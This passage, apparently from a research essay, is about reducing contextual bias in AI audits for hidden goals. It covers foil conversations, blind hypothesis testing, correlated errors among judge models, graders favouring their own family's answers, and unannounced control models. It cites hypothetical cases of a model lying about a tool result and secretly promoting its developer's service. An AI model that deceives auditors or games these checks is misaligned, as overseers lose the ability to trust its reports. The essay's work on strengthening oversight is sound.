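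Innocent conversations can also serve as foils. For the 491 case, the manager could include a conversation in which the tool correctly returned 491, one in which it returned 492 and the model pointed out the error, and one in which the model had instructions to lie about the result. If deception appears in the readouts for all three, its appearance is weak evidence of lying. If it appears before the answer only when the model had instructions to lie, its absence before the answer in the real case becomes much stronger evidence of innocence. Neither published account of the case describes such a comparison.

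The forensic evidence for foils is encouraging but limited. In the worksheet by Quigley-McBride and colleagues, the rating for a suspect sample's biasing power drops from 4 to 2 when the sample appears among foils. In their notes, they attribute this to foils making examiners more conservative, which reduces false matches but doesn't necessarily make examiners better at telling true matches from false ones. An overcautious AI auditor could miss hidden goals, so a test of foils should count misses as well as false alarms.

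### When to withhold nothing

Auditors who are generating hypotheses need as much context as possible, and hiding the incident report from them would only slow them down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that auditors usually start with only vague ideas about why a model behaved oddly, and that NLAs are useful because nobody has to turn those ideas into precise questions first. A biased or even false suggestion does limited harm at this stage, provided that someone tests it later and it doesn't crowd out other ideas.

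Bias can enter when the person who forms a hypothesis from a conversation also uses that conversation to decide whether the hypothesis is true. The investigation of why early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in other languages shows how to separate the two jobs. One readout suggested that the model had inferred early on that a user was really Russian. The researchers then examined five conversations that had each ended in a different language, and used a program to count every mention of a language in the readouts. The language that the model eventually used came up consistently before the switch, while other foreign languages hardly came up at all. Those other languages served as a comparison, and the program counted words without regard to the hypothesis. The researchers also changed "vodka" to "champagne" in the Russian case, and the model still answered in Russian.

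A fully informed auditor could send hypotheses to the information manager, who would mix them with other candidates and pass them all to a fresh copy of the AI analyst without saying which one the auditor favours. The analyst would then test them on conversations that were not used to form them.

An analyst who checks a readout for confabulation also needs the source conversation, because an invented quotation can't be identified without the text it supposedly came from. The analyst therefore receives the conversation at step 3 rather than at the end. It should include the target's instructions, which are task-relevant by the definition that crime laboratories use. In the 491 case, the analyst has to know that the model was instructed to report results accurately in order to say whether it broke that instruction. An analyst who didn't know that the tool's output was hidden from the user might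 also not see why a false report would go unnoticed. All of this can be provided without revealing that anyone suspects the model of lying.

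## How could an AI auditor's finding be checked independently?

Suppose that 5% of models have a hidden goal, and that an AI auditor detects half of these and falsely accuses 10% of the rest. Out of 2,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal, and the auditor finds 50 of them. It also accuses 190 of the 1,900 clean models. Only 50 of its 240 accusations, or about 21%, are right.

Now suppose a second auditor with the same error rates examines every model, and the developer acts only when both accuse a model. If their errors are independent, they both accuse 25 of the models with a hidden goal and 19 of the clean ones, so about 57% of their joint accusations are right, but they detect only a quarter of the hidden goals. If the second auditor always agrees with the first, there are still 240 accusations and only 21% are right, even though two auditors now support each one.

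### Do different models make different mistakes?

The easiest second auditor to find is a fresh copy of the first, which hasn't been given the first one's conclusion but has the same training. If that training leads it to mistake clumsiness for deceit, both copies will wrongly report deceit.

Even a model from another company may make similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when from different companies.

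In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right 72% of the time. If the models had been just as accurate individually but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

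Kohli summarises this as an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.6.

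Researchers disagree about how much it helps to use a model from a different family. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of language models to check product labels for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models in different families. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found almost no difference among leading models. The correlation was 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. It averaged 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. They found much lower correlations, averaging 0.07, only when they paired a leading model with a small open one.

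These correlations show what a second opinion might be worth in the invented example. If each auditor accuses a given type of model with probability p, then

p(both accuse) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

with p = 0.5 for models that have a hidden goal and p = 0.1 for clean ones.

| Correlation between the auditors' errors | Hidden goals both detect | Clean models both accuse | Joint accusations that are right |
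|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25% | 1% | 57% |
| 0.07 (a leading model and a small open one) | 27% | 1.6% | 46% |
| 0.39 (Kohli's nine judges) | 35% | 4.5% | 29% |
| 0.56 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) | 39% | 6% | 25% |
| 1 (identical) | 50% | 10% | 21% |

At a correlation of 0.56, the second auditor adds almost nothing. The row for 0.07 is too optimistic because it assumes that the small model is as good an auditor as the large one. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the small models were correct about 66% of the time and the three leading ones about 92%. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, but the majority vote of all eleven was still slightly less accurate than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

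Some of the shared errors may not be errors. Kohli treats the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so nine models might be marked wrong for sharing a reasonable minority view of an ambiguous sentence. Wrong labels had little effect on Hossain and colleagues' estimate for ten small judges, which were often wrong themselves. Wrong labels matter more for a judge that is marked wrong only 8% of the time. If 4% of the labels were wrong, half of that judge's recorded errors would be mistakes in the answer key, and every accurate judge would share them.

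None of these experiments involved audits for hidden goals. Researchers could measure the correlation directly by giving auditors from several families the same mixture of clean models and model organisms.

### Judges and familiar answers

Developers also use language models to grade an auditor's report, and a grader may favour text that resembles its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did, and all eight showed this tendency. Revealing which model wrote each answer made the effect slightly smaller, so hiding authorship does not solve the problem.

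The preference also extends to other models in the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four older families of open models in *Who Judges Matters* and never let a model judge its own output. Answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges in the same family than from other judges. Models found text from their own family easier to predict, and controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%.

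A judge's apparent preference for its own work may have little to do with authorship. A judge that can't solve a mathematics problem will give a wrong answer, and may later prefer that answer to a correct one because it still can't solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often chose the other model's wrong answer too. Across repetitions of four earlier studies, this effect accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent preference.

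Ansari and colleagues compared different judges on the same answer, so they can't tell whether a judge favours its own writing or any answer that shares its beliefs. The difference matters little for an audit, because in both cases a grader from the auditor's model family will tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

### A second model that reads the first one's reasoning

*Chain-of-Models* tests whether a model from another family can correct a biased judgment. Qwen2.5-72B answered questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, each with a misleading cue, such as a claim that 87% of respondents had chosen a particular wrong option. A reviewer then read the question, the cue, and Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer. The table shows how often each reviewer was right when the cue was a false majority. Qwen alone was right 83% of the time.

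| Reviewer | Working alone | After reading Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 88.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.5% | 72.5% |
| GLM-5 | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 40.0% |

Of the five models, only GPT-4o improved. Kimi scored highest when working alone and lowest as a reviewer. Deference can't explain this, because a reviewer that copied every answer would have scored 83%. Under the published instructions, reviewers choose "A or B", which suits a comparison of two responses better than a multiple-choice question, so some reviewers may have misunderstood the format.

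The researchers then chose a reviewer for each kind of cue, using GLM-5 when the user had stated an opinion and GPT-4o otherwise. On questions they had not used to make this choice, accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 80.5% for Qwen alone and 82.4% with GPT-4o as the only reviewer. But they assumed the kind of cue was known, which it often wouldn't be in an audit. The whole gain over GPT-4o came from GLM-5, which did almost as well on those questions without seeing Qwen's work (88.5%) as with it (89.0%). Kimi alone averaged 88.6% across all four kinds of cue. The system therefore helps a developer who must keep Qwen as the first judge, for example because of cost, but a developer free to choose could have done equally well with one better model.

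A second model that reviews a finding after seeing the first model's reasoning is not blind, much like a firearms examiner who knows a colleague's conclusion. An audit should save the reviewer's own answer before showing it that reasoning, and should withhold the misleading cue from both models.

### Experiments on the target

Changing the prompt and measuring how the target responds can reveal an error that every auditor has made. In the invented hosting case, the auditor suspects that the assistant promotes its developer's service. To test this, the auditor could make two versions of 100 conversations, one in which the developer's service is the cheapest and one in which a competitor's is, and have a program count how often the assistant recommends the developer's service. If it does so 90 times in the first version and 12 times in the second, it is probably choosing by price. If the counts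 are 90 and 85, the suspicion is much stronger, and the auditor could replace the developer's name with an invented one to see whether the name matters.

Karvonen and colleagues, who used such edits in CHIVE, found the agent's written explanations "often compelling" but relied only on the measured results.

Edits show what changes the behaviour, but that is not always enough to identify a goal. An auditor can also choose edits that are likely to confirm a suspicion. It helps to write down in advance which result would refute the suspicion. HYVE, an agent described in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), does this when investigating what individual components of a language model do. It proposes a role for a component before it sees a list of standard roles, then specifies an experiment and the results that would support or refute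 the proposal. The experiment might switch the component off or replace its activations with those from another input. However, HYVE decides whether its own hypothesis has passed. An audit could leave that decision to a separate model or a numerical threshold set in advance.

### A second method without a language model

Verbalizers, investigator agents and SAE labels usually depend on language models, so they may agree because they share a bias. Word counts, searches of the training data and simple statistical classifiers do not have that particular weakness.

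*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The researchers trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and gave it a small reward for each message it sent. SAE features suggested that the model had started to send duplicate messages. While investigating this, the researchers noticed that it was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A keyword search, which requires no judgment from a language model, confirmed what the features had shown.

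A different method can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper, faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. Shared training is one possible reason, but all the judges may also have applied the scoring rules too literally, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. An auditor who trains a classifier on labels written by Claude is also still relying on a language model.

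### Does the explanation help someone else predict?

A good explanation should help a judge who didn't propose it make predictions. Yan and colleagues applied this test to hypotheses about how their Diplomacy player had changed during training. Three language models each read two short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which was which, first without a hypothesis and then with one. A hypothesis passed if it made the guesses significantly more accurate. Three human experts had separately rated many of the hypotheses for helpfulness.

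| Source of the hypotheses | Experts' average rating (0 to 1) | Hypotheses that passed |
|---|---|---|
| A language model's summaries of the games | 0.90 | 3 of 14 |
| Groups of related SAE features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 |
| Single SAE features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 |

The experts liked the summarizer's hypotheses best, but these failed the test most often. They were harder to confirm because they tended to describe strategies that unfold over a whole game, such as proposing a pact while planning an attack, and the test passages were only 250 tokens long. Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the summaries and served as one of the three judges, but this is more likely to have helped the summarizer than hurt it.

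The test was easier for the SAE hypotheses than it sounds because one of the two passages came from places where the described behaviour occurred. A judge could spot it and follow the hypothesis without knowing whether the behaviour had become more common. When the researchers chose both passages at random, the average gain for SAE features was still 7 percentage points, compared with 8 before.

The three judges hardly agreed with each other at first, but agreed substantially once they had read a hypothesis. A shared hint can produce agreement even if it is false, so their accuracy is better evidence. When all three agreed, they were right 97% of the time. People found the hypotheses harder to use. Among 32 volunteers, the best hypothesis raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because several pairs of passages contained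 no foreign language.

A judge may also predict well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers on a set of examples, half of which the classifiers had got wrong. A model that gave the correct label for every example would have scored 50%, but models with no information about the classifier scored above 70% on several datasets. An auditor therefore has to measure how much an explanation adds to the judge's score, as Yan and colleagues did.

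An explanation can greatly improve predictions even if it explains nothing. When Poché and colleagues hid the names of the categories, an "explanation" that only named the predicted category beat every real method. In the hosting case, "the assistant wants to recommend the company's service" would help a judge predict more recommendations without identifying their cause.

### Control cases

Roytburg and colleagues' substitute answers served as a control. They showed how judges behaved when they could not be favouring themselves, which changed the meaning of the original result. An audit can use controls in the same way, and an information manager can insert them unannounced, as crime laboratories do with mock cases in blind proficiency tests.

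The simplest control is an unmodified model. The manager gives it a neutral label and sends it to the auditor with the same instructions as the real target. If the auditor reports a hidden goal, the report is probably a false alarm. Prasanna and colleagues' auditor raised many of these about ordinary models. The manager should check surprising reports before counting them as false alarms, because ordinary models can have tendencies that nobody planted.

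A control for readouts would swap activations between conversations. The analyst receives a real conversation about hosting, but the tool reads activations from another conversation about hosting. If the readouts still seem to confirm the suspected goal, the support must come from something other than the target's activations in the first conversation, such as the wording of the question, the tool's training or the analyst's expectations. The manager should swap whole activations rather than scramble the numbers within them, because scrambled numbers could make the tool produce gibberish and reveal the control. The analyst passes by reporting that the readouts don't fit the conversation.

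A few controls can't show that an auditor is reliable. An auditor that falsely accuses 10% of clean models has about a 4% chance of examining 30 of them without a false accusation. At a 5% rate, the chance is 21%, so a perfect record on 30 controls would not rule out a 5% rate. With that rate, only about a third of the accusations in the opening example would be right. Human auditors rarely have time for hundreds of controls, but a developer can run many copies of an AI auditor. Some of the controls should be model organisms, since an auditor that never makes an accusation would pass every test on clean models.

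A suitable control is hard to find for commercial models. The ideal control, the same model without the suspected goal, doesn't exist. An earlier version may share the goal, and an unrelated model may differ so much that the auditor recognises it. Unannounced controls would also fail if the auditor could guess which cases were controls, as some of Houston's firearms examiners did.

### What an audit report should disclose

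Readers can judge an auditor's independence only if the report describes how the audit worked. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend disclosing who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the result. The researchers took 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, and scored the disclosure of each item from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Practice may have improved since then. METR, for example, disclosed its terms for testing Mythos 5.2.

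To assess contextual bias, a reader needs some further details.

| The report states | A reader can then judge |
|---|---|
| What each person and AI agent knew before reaching a conclusion | Whether one suspicion influenced several of them |
| Which model family each auditor, tool and grader comes from | Whether they are likely to share errors |
| The exact questions to each tool, and all of its readouts | Whether the quoted readouts are typical |
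| Each auditor's first conclusion and later changes | How much they agreed before they talked |
| The results on control cases | How often the auditor accuses clean models |

A standard could require all this, but a badly written one can make a weak audit look strong. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied ASB 018, a US standard for testing software that interprets DNA mixtures. The software calculates how much better one explanation of a mixture fits than another, for example that the suspect contributed to it rather than a stranger. Before using the software in real cases, a laboratory has to test which samples it handles reliably. This depends partly on the number of people in the mixture and the amount of DNA.

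Those limits can determine whether a jury hears the evidence. Federal courts have excluded the software's results because a sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. Another court treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the software's results.

Jin and colleagues examined five public test reports and judged that all of them could count as compliant with ASB 018. Yet the reports did not describe errors as failures or limit the software's use based on them, and they left out details an outsider would need to check their claims. Five reports are a small sample, and whether they comply is partly a matter of interpretation. Jin and colleagues identify this room for interpretation as a weakness of the standard. It leaves important terms undefined and tells laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain factors, which they can do with little or no testing.

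A standard that told AI auditors to "consider contextual bias" would have the same flaw, because an auditor could satisfy it with a single sentence in the report. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what, the minimum amount of testing, and the steps in between. For an AI audit, such a rule might require someone outside the audit team to state in advance how many false accusations would make the auditor's findings unusable, insert at least 30 clean models, and publish the number of false accusations.
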